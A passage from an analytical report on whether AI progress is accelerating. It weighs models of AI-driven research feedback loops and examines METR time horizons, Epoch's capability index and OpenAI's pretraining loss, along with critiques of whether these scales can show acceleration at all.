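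They then compared this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI tools helped engineers. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The authors doubt that figure, but even if it is accurate, a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point. A doubling of software efficiency would therefore raise research input by about half instead of doubling it.

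In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) used the same model but wrote that the loop would need to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. The numbers in the paper imply a shortfall of less than a factor of two, so the difference must lie in the inputs. The following table varies them one or two at a time. Each row assumes that the productivity gain came over the same 16 points.

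| Gain in research from AI | Strength of loop (1 = self-sustaining) | How much stronger it must be |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times, all counted as research input | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| 2 times, all counted | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| 1.4 times, all counted | 0.14 | 7.3 times |
| 4 times, but labour is only a third of research | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| 4 times, all counted, with software efficiency rising 10 times a year | 1.18 | Already strong enough |

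Naam's range is easy to reach. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and staff at AI companies may well overestimate their own speed-up. Counting the fourfold gain in full also treats faster engineering as faster research, though engineers still have to wait for experiments. I would put more weight on the middle rows than on the first. But the last row, which uses a published estimate of software progress, puts the loop over the threshold. The calculation can therefore place the loop anywhere from far below the threshold to already past it, depending on two quantities that nobody outside the companies has measured well.

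The 9% figure is also an average over the whole period since early 2025, and the latest models may contribute much more per point than earlier ones did. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the link is probably getting stronger, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 had. METR's later study of Anthropic also suggests this, as it attributes most of a recent speed-up there to AI.

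Naam describes the estimate as a "tentative calibration" and says it should change as better data arrive. I think it is reasonable evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about 2027.

### Would a million copies help?

Many forecasts of an explosion rely on a company being able to run millions of AI researchers at once, far more than it could hire. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* sets out the assumptions that such forecasts make about λ. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, so λ is about 1.4.

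Naam argues that teams of AI agents do much worse than this on hard problems. In the clearest experiments with larger teams, each tenfold increase in the number of agents added the same gain as the last, or a smaller one. Such gains are at most logarithmic, and they would keep the loop from running away, because a logarithm grows more slowly than any positive power of A, so any positive β would eventually outweigh them.

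Naam also cites OpenAI figures that show researchers using 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) but running only 1.6 times as many experiments. This is better evidence for a compute bottleneck than for a low λ, because the number of experiments depends on how many chips each researcher can use. The AI may also have improved the experiments without increasing their number, by helping to design them better or analyse them more thoroughly.

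Running more copies of a model is only one way to increase research. Each new model is also more capable and faster than the last. Experiments that add agents but keep the model the same leave out both effects, so they can't rule out runaway progress driven by better models.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts most weight on these other effects. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith quotes Patel's argument and contrasts it with Naam's. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous open problems within a few years. In both fields, a computer can check many of the answers, and a researcher with enough patience and a wide enough knowledge of neighbouring fields can reach plenty of results. Patel also calculates that an automated researcher that worked ten times as fast as a person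 and never stopped would do about 50 times as much work in a week. He accepts in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work.

The comparison with mathematics makes it more plausible that AI will become an excellent researcher. It is weaker evidence that the loop will sustain itself, because a proof, unlike an idea in AI research, can be tested without a training run. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

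But a loop that slows down could still produce large gains first. Take the slowing case, with λ = 1 and β = 1.5, and suppose that human researchers had been doubling software efficiency once a year. AI then replaces them one for one and does 50 times as much work. The first doubling takes about a week, and each later one takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. Software efficiency would still double almost nine times in the first year, a gain of nearly 500-fold. Eleven doublings would take a little over two years, and by then the pace would be almost back to one a year.

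That calculation assumes that experiments keep up with the extra labour. If they stay fixed and σ is 0.5, as in the earlier table, 50 times the labour less than doubles research input, and the first doubling takes about six months instead of a week.

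## What do the public measurements of AI models show?

If AI is already speeding up its own development substantially, new models should be improving at a rising rate. Three public measures go back far enough to check this: METR's time horizon, Epoch AI's index, and pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Improvement sped up around 2024 on the time horizon and the index, but not until early 2026 on pretraining loss.

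### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures how long each task takes people by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. AI agents then attempt each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example of a long task: debugging a complex system in which every fix uncovers a new problem. A thousand one-hour maths problems wouldn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one.

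For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which we can write as

probability of success = σ(β·log₂(h/t)).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the logarithm is 0 and the probability of success is 50%, so h is called the 50% time horizon.

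If h is two hours and β is 0.6, the model has a 65% chance of completing a one-hour task, 35% for a four-hour task and 23% for an eight-hour task. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. This example supports Gary Marcus's objection, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that 50% is a low threshold for work that people have to rely on. But as long as β stays the same, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double at the same rate. METR finds very similar trends for the two, so the choice of threshold matters much less for judging whether progress is accelerating.

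The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also averages over very uneven abilities. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial to show whether AI will replace knowledge workers. A computer scores all of them, and none involves working with anyone else. Witkin also says that METR timed a tiny and biased sample of people. METR accepts much of the complaint about realism, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that on real work inside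 OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implies. A long horizon therefore overstates what a model can do in an office. It could still be a fair guide to changes in the speed of progress, unless the gap between tests and real work is widening, as Naam believes.

### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same S-shaped function. A model's score on a benchmark is

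score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. Take a benchmark with D = 140 and α = 0.15. A model with a capability of 120 scores about 5% on it, one at 140 scores 50%, and one at 160 scores 95%. Outside that range the benchmark barely separates one model from another, which is why a single test can't track many years of progress.

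Using only the scores, Epoch has a computer find the values of C, D and α that together best reproduce them. A model from 2023 can be compared with one from 2026, even if they have no informative benchmark in common, because models released in between were tested on both older and newer benchmarks. On the resulting scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

A model's overall score can hide differences between subjects, so which model leads depends partly on the mix of tests. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall score of 166 for OpenAI's Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra reached a record 170 on maths benchmarks alone, but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable's 167.

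### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token that actually comes next. A lower loss is better, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

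OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, calls this quantity log-perplexity and reports values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, the models gave the right token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. The test text is OpenAI's own code. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes one of them explaining that they chose this code because it isn't public, so the models can't have memorised it.

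No model can reach a loss of zero, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable. OpenAI doesn't know the lowest possible loss, which makes any change hard to interpret. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss is 0.6, but only about a quarter if it is 0.3.

### Eight curves, tested on later results

The most careful test for acceleration so far is Epoch AI's April 2026 study, which compared eight curves on four measures: Epoch's own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several maths benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. In the formulas below, t is time and the other letters are constants.

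| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Stays the same |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Changes once, possibly with a jump in level |
| Line with a break | One line, or two that meet at a date chosen by the data | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Keeps rising, but ever more slowly |
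| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t0)^p | Keeps rising, at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t0 − t) | Becomes infinite at the date t0 |

The curves for the time horizon describe its logarithm, so a straight line means exponential growth and the exponential curve means double-exponential growth.

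A quadratic can never fit past data worse than a straight line, because it includes the straight line as a special case. Epoch therefore tested the curves on data it hadn't used to fit them. For its own index, it fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and measured the error in the curve's predictions for later models. It then added one more model to the data, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the record. It compared the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch also removed single models, or blocks covering a tenth of the period, to see whether the same curve still performed best.

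Progress had sped up on the index, the time horizon and the maths measure. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions for these measures. In that analysis, reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The hyperbola did not give the best predictions, but several other accelerating curves predicted progress well enough that Epoch couldn't determine the growth rate.

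The split may also have benefited from hindsight. Epoch drew up its list in 2026, when reasoning models were already well known to have been a turning point, whereas a quadratic fit uses only the scores to detect any change of pace.

The example below shows how long a single increase in speed can look like steady acceleration. One measure gains 8 points a year for two years and 16 points a year after that. A second measure follows the quadratic 4t + 2t², so it speeds up continuously.

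| Year | One step up | Steady acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 32 | 30 |
| 4 | 48 | 48 |
| 5 | 64 | 70 |
| 6 | 80 | 96 |

The two differ by at most 2 points over the first four years, which is within the usual error of a score on Epoch's index. By year 6 they are 16 points apart. Epoch's study covered about as many years as the top part of this table, so its result is good evidence that the pace rose but weak evidence about whether it will rise again.

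Progress on WeirdML followed a single straight line. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained their models for. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change. Still, the exception fits a pattern, because the three measures on which progress sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much in abilities that are harder to check.

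### METR's doubling times

METR based its original estimate of a seven-month doubling time on models released from 2019 to early 2025. An exponential curve fitted the data better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Estimates of the doubling time for more recent periods are shorter.

| Tasks used | Period | Doubling time in days | Range | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019–2025 | 196 | 162–223 | 3.6 times |
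| Original | From 2023 | 165 | 129–211 | 4.6 times |
| Revised, January 2026 | From 2023 | 131 | 107–161 | 6.9 times |
| Original | From 2024 | 109 | – | 10 times |
| Revised, January 2026 | From 2024 | 89 | – | 17 times |

With either set of tasks, a later starting date gives a faster pace, as it would if progress were accelerating. But the choice of tasks also affects the result. METR (2026) compared the two sets over the same period and mostly on the same models, and the growth rate was about a quarter higher with the revised tasks. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The 129-day figure mentioned earlier, which follows a March 2026 correction to METR's fitting, has a range of 104 to 158 days, according to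 Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The first four rows are METR's estimates from January 2026. METR first estimated about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, close to the figure Todd used, but its current estimate is lower. Even the 12-hour estimate is uncertain. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

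The noise comes from a shortage of hard tasks. METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Only 31 of the 228 revised tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them, so the other lengths are estimates. Metavert also reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on these long tasks as illegitimate. The original set had even fewer long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted 14 in the range that mattered for the best models of the time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning problems, and OpenAI openly trains its coding models for both.

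Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than their growth rate. If METR's estimates of task length were all twice too high, every horizon would also be twice too high, but the doubling time would be the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. A systematic error as large as the usual differences between people could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. One untested bias is that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look too short and could make growth seem slower than it is.

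Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calculated in January that the long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and guessed 24 hours to allow for faster recent growth. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, concluded that the forecast had been much too cautious. This is evidence of a faster pace, but a result from one model is not enough to confirm it. On the old seven-month trend, the record would have risen from about five hours to about six and a half between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and six and a half hours is within the range for Opus 4.6.

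In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of around 16 hours, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its main page gives no horizon for several later models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR now also has its own capability index. The best-known evidence for acceleration therefore became much weaker just as people began to announce a singularity.

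### The fall in OpenAI's loss

In its November post, OpenAI gave the loss for its models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), writing for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit.

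OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. The loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in five or six months if the recent pace continues, or in about three years at the earlier pace.

The factor of seven is uncertain. METR has since given a range of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The slow period is also an unusual baseline. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 the loss dropped by 0.08 within about a year, then hardly moved until GPT-4.5. The pace of 2026 is at most about twice the pace of that earlier drop. Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. METR reads it as also falling faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. The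 companies use different test texts, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

A change in measurement might explain part of the flat stretch. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* mentions a concern that OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected switch would hide some of the progress after GPT-4 and exaggerate the later acceleration. It wouldn't explain the fall in 2026, because those models all came after the switch. Toby Ord has also wondered whether the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test text is small. Mowshowitz doubts this is the explanation.

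The larger difficulty is that loss and capability can change independently. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, compared OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index. The Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from IT之家, gives the figures.

| Model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
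| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Capability rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. The gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and a grader rewards good results. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but was much less capable. The acceleration of 2024 therefore did not show up in the loss.

In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. The loss began to fall quickly, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's shows a break then. In a METR note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores when the loss is flat, and slower progress could offset the effect of a falling loss. If so, the loss record may show one source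 of progress taking over from another while the overall pace stays roughly the same, much like the staggered S-curves that Ge and colleagues described. Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich present this as a hypothesis.

### Causes that could work only once

OpenAI attributes the 2026 fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and "only in a smaller part to automation", though it says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) says that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had plenty of unused room to train larger models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, which matches the date of the break, as the result of two years of research. gw thinks METR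 should have treated this ordinary explanation as the default.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* supports gw, because it was written in 2025, before anyone could see the break. It reported that GPT-5 had used less computing for pretraining than GPT-4.5. Each full generation of GPT had used about a hundred times as much as the last, and another such step would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Researchers had meanwhile found cheaper ways to improve models. Researchers at Epoch expected GPT-6 to return to larger pretraining runs. A pause followed by catching up would produce a flat line and then a steep one, even if AI systems did none of the research. The later pace would then depend on how fast OpenAI can add chips.

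Larger training runs explain less of the progress at Anthropic. Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ calculations in training. That threshold is a tenth of what Transformer estimated for a full generational step to GPT-5.

The leading explanation for the acceleration of 2024 is that the computing used for reinforcement learning started small and grew quickly. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of computing and reinforcement learning uses 1. Increasing reinforcement learning a hundredfold raises the total only from 101 to 200, so a company can do it within a year or two. Another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total to 1,100. Once reinforcement learning has caught up with pretraining, it can grow only as fast as the whole computing budget. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued that the two were already nearly level by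 the time of xAI's Grok 4 in mid-2025, and that the whole episode might bring the long-run trend forward by less than a year.

Epoch's index shows no sign of a slowdown up to November 2026, although the mechanism is convincing and should have caused one. Reinforcement learning may have had more room to grow than this argument implies, or pretraining may have revived in time to replace it.

Companies can also pay for better results by letting a model reason for longer on each task, as reasoning models do, but this spending can't grow faster than budgets forever. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that this probably isn't the main cause of recent gains. The discussion of it proposes comparing how fast the cost per task and the time horizon double. If both double every four months, the AI's cost per hour of human work stays the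 same, and the trend is affordable. If the cost doubles every two months while the horizon still doubles every four, the cost rises 64-fold in a year and the horizon eightfold, so each hour of human work becomes eight times as expensive to replace. Marcus points to another source of gains, the tools around the model, such as programs that run and check its code. Adding these tools for the first time could help a great deal, and later refinements may help less.

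The timing of speed-ups at individual companies provides some evidence about whether these explanations or AI-driven research caused them. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, points out that the speed-up that year on Epoch's index was a speed-up at OpenAI, which then overtook everyone else. Anthropic's models showed no change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. (Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a factor of about 1.9 on Anthropic's own index, which includes unreleased models.) Each company therefore sped up once. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 rise, when they were too weak to help much, so nostalgebraist asks why the later and very similar rise at Anthropic should need a cause other than large-scale reinforcement learning.

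Kaplan's figures count somewhat against that view. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 7 points higher on AECI than the previous Sonnet at almost the same loss. Reinforcement learning was evidently improving Anthropic's models well before late 2025. For nostalgebraist to be right, Anthropic must have expanded reinforcement learning much further in the second half of that year, and the public scores can't show whether it did.

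## Can these measurements show acceleration at all?

Comparing the pace of progress in two periods assumes that a point, or a doubling, represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. In an August essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI meets this condition. Epoch's index rises in a roughly straight line, while METR's time horizon curves upwards. Lewis argues that the two charts show essentially the same picture with the vertical axis stretched differently, and that neither axis measures capability itself.

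### What the word "accelerating" requires

| Scale | What the numbers fix | Example | What you can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Finishing places in a race | Ann beat Bob |
| Interval | Order and size of steps | Temperature in Celsius | Today's rise was twice yesterday's |
| Ratio | Order, size of steps and a true zero | Weight, running time, money | This costs twice as much |

Finishing places in a race don't show the gaps between runners. The winner may finish a tenth of a second ahead of second place, and second place a minute ahead of third, but the places are still 1, 2 and 3. On the Celsius scale, equal differences in degrees are equal differences in temperature. The steps from 10 to 20 to 30 degrees are equal, and they remain equal in Fahrenheit, at 50, 68 and 86. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, since 68 is not twice 50.

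Progress is accelerating if this year's gain is larger than last year's. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every change by the same number, so the larger change stays larger. But if scores only show which models are better, any other numbers in the same order would be equally valid, and they could change which gain is larger. Suppose the best model scores 10, 20 and 30 in successive years, which looks like steady progress. Squaring the scores gives 100, 400 and 900, which looks like acceleration, while taking their square roots gives 3.2, 4.5 and 5.5, which looks like a slowdown.

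Measuring exponential growth also requires a scale with a true zero. The series 1, 2, 4, 8 doubles at each step, but adding 10 to every number changes the growth rates to 9%, 17% and 29%. Epoch's index has no true zero. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that Epoch sets the scale by assigning fixed scores to two models, and an earlier version of the index put GPT-5 at 2.7 instead of 150. On such an index, "AI is improving exponentially" has no definite meaning, and acceleration can only mean that the number of points gained per year is rising.

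Even a mathematical singularity can disappear with a change of scale. The hyperbola from the start of this report, y = 1/(1 − 0.5t), reaches infinity in year 2. Replacing y with z = 2(1 − 1/y) keeps every value in the same order. When y is 1, 2, 4 and 8, z is 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75, which are also the times, in years, when y reaches those values. So z rises in a straight line and equals 2 in year 2.

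Something like this could happen with METR's measure. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), mentions a good argument that an AI able to match people at everything would have an infinite time horizon, because no task would be too long for it. If so, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially, even if the underlying ability improves steadily. Forecasts depend heavily on how this happens. Kwa reports that changing how much easier or harder one model assumes each doubling is than the last moves its date for the first automated programmer between 2028 and 2050.

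### One dataset, two curves

The essay's main example uses METR's test results. Lewis compared each model's raw score, the percentage of METR's tasks it completed, with its time horizon, and found that about six points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. Suppose a series of models starts with a score of 40% and a horizon of 15 minutes, then gains six points every four months.

| Month | Tasks completed | Time horizon |
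|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 15 minutes |
| 4 | 46% | 30 minutes |
| 8 | 52% | 1 hour |
| 12 | 58% | 2 hours |
| 16 | 64% | 4 hours |
| 20 | 70% | 8 hours |

The middle column plots as a straight line and the right-hand column as an exponential curve, even though both describe the same models on the same tasks.

Lewis then treats the horizon literally as an amount of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than the 293 minutes between no ability at all and Opus 4.5, so one version update would exceed all earlier progress in computing. Lewis admits that this comparison may be unfair, since Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its horizon is very uncertain. At 80% success, the gain was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But anything that doubles every six months gains more in its latest seven months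 than in its whole earlier history, so the same odd result would keep recurring.

It disappears if you count doublings instead of minutes. Opus 4.6 is then 1.3 doublings ahead of Opus 4.5, which is about six doublings ahead of GPT-4. Lewis argues for counting this way because the time people need rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. An exam question for doctoral students in mathematics might take an amateur weeks with the textbooks. METR's engineers did some tasks from their own code about ten times as fast as outside contractors, partly because they already knew the code. Few people would conclude that the engineers were ten times as capable.

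The upward curve of METR's chart is therefore not evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI accounted for this by taking the logarithm of the time horizon before comparing curves.

### Michell's challenge

The intervals on Epoch's index come from the S-shaped curve that links scores to capability. If three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on a benchmark with a typical slope, the curve places the second model one unit above the first and the third two units above the second. Epoch chose this curve by convention. Lewis notes that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the benchmark data about equally well. But he thinks the choice of curve makes little difference to the overall picture, because the index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models.

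He puts more weight on Epoch's assumption that the curve relating score to ability has the same basic shape for every benchmark, with only the difficulty and slope varying. If that assumption fails, the scores determine only the order of the models. There is no obvious reason why scores on chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all rise with ability in the same way.

Psychologists have long debated this. Joel Michell argues that psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits, assumes in its models that these traits are quantities instead of testing whether they are. A classical IQ test ranks people and then spreads the ranks along a bell curve. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal because of the bell curve, but nobody has shown that they represent equal differences in intelligence.

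Michell also raised a puzzle about precision. Suppose high jumpers attempt ten bars at unknown heights, and each jumper always clears the bars below a personal limit and never clears any above it. The results put the jumpers and bars in order but don't show the distances between them. A statistician can estimate those distances only if jumpers sometimes fail at bars they usually clear. A more precise test would therefore provide less information about distances, which is strange if the test was measuring them. Lewis sees a possible answer in success rates that change gradually. These may contain real information about ability, but only if the failures depend on ability and aren't just noise in the test.

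Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes its index as linear, so that in theory a 10-point jump is equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. Epoch accepts that other things we care about need not rise linearly with the score, and that a trend's slope means nothing by itself. But it maintains that a change in slope shows faster or slower progress. That claim depends on the scale having equal intervals, which Lewis disputes.

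People's impressions don't clearly support Epoch either. In an early version of the method, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people had found the later step less impressive. Its developers suggested that sparse data on older models might explain the mismatch, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the step feel smaller. Lewis thinks the step sizes come from the statistical model's assumptions, so there was little reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

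### Was the 2024 speed-up an artefact?

Stretching a scale smoothly can make a straight trend curve gradually, but it can't create a sudden bend. Lewis can therefore explain the 2024 speed-up as a fault in the measurements only if the units change fairly abruptly at some point on the scale. He proposes one such point for METR's tasks and another for Epoch's index.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), combined three sets of tasks. The current version has 66 very short tasks (SWAA), 157 mostly longer ones (HCAST) and five research problems that take about a day (RE-Bench). A long task resembles a chain of short ones. Suppose one model gets each step right 90% of the time and another 95%. Their scores differ by 5 points on single steps but by 25 points on chains of ten, where they succeed 35% and 60% of the time. Long tasks therefore separate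 models more, so steady improvement would raise the total score faster once models had mastered the short tasks. Lewis finds that scores began to rise faster once they reached about 25%, close to the point where the short tasks run out.

A result from METR fits this account. For METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry edited Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results were strictly better. Lewis's explanation is that METR fits one slope to both sets of tasks, so without the failures on short tasks, the curve follows the steeper pattern of the long ones and crosses 50% earlier. Barry gives a simpler reason, that METR's curve allows for almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few of them distort the whole fit. That would happen even if the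 two sets separated models equally well.

A bend in the score also doesn't necessarily mean an equal bend in the horizon. The horizon depends on where success crosses 50%, and each task's position depends on how long people take to do it. A group of tasks that separates models more sharply can therefore raise the score faster without moving the horizon much. In Lewis's own comparison, each point of score corresponded to a somewhat larger gain in horizon before the join between the sets than after it, which would cancel part of the bend.

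The suspected cause for Epoch's index is a change in the mix of benchmarks. Many new ones appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly for maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as companies began to release models trained for such work. Lewis calculates that these benchmarks are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or about twice as steep without a statistical adjustment that shrinks the slopes. Epoch's model allows for different slopes but assumes all benchmarks measure the same general ability. If the newer ones test reasoning more heavily, a gain in reasoning may show up in the index as a gain in general ability.

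The other two measures in Epoch's study fit this explanation too. WeirdML, which showed no speed-up, is a single, less steep benchmark. In the maths index, the one test from before 2024 is 30–40% less steep than the later ones. The index and the time horizon may therefore share a fault instead of confirming each other. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier forum post on which Lewis builds, warns more generally that 20 benchmarks showing the same trend might amount to only three independent pieces of evidence.

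Lewis calls this account "far from conclusive". The benchmarks may have become steeper while Epoch's model correctly adjusted for the change. Older benchmarks may also look less steep only because most of the models tested on them are recent and score near the maximum. Lewis didn't refit the index with only earlier or later benchmarks. Epoch's explanation for WeirdML, that companies hadn't trained models for its unusual conditions, predicts the same result. The artefact is possible, but so far Lewis has shown only that it is consistent with the data.

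### METR's own doubts

Kwa defends the long-run trend by arguing that it covers a wide enough range for the slope to be similar whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. That is true of the average since 2019, but the difference matters for a claim of acceleration, which compares early progress with late progress. GPT-4 came about four years after GPT-2 and had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. If GPT-2's horizon was half a second, the doubling time between the two models was five and a half months. If it was three seconds, the doubling time was about eight months, which makes the later pace look like a much bigger change.

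Kwa also passes on a concern from Tom Cunningham that consistent errors in METR's estimated lengths for long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Suppose the horizon really doubled three times in a year, or once every four months. If METR's estimates were correct for the shortest tasks in that range but double the true length for the longest, METR would record four doublings, or one every three months.

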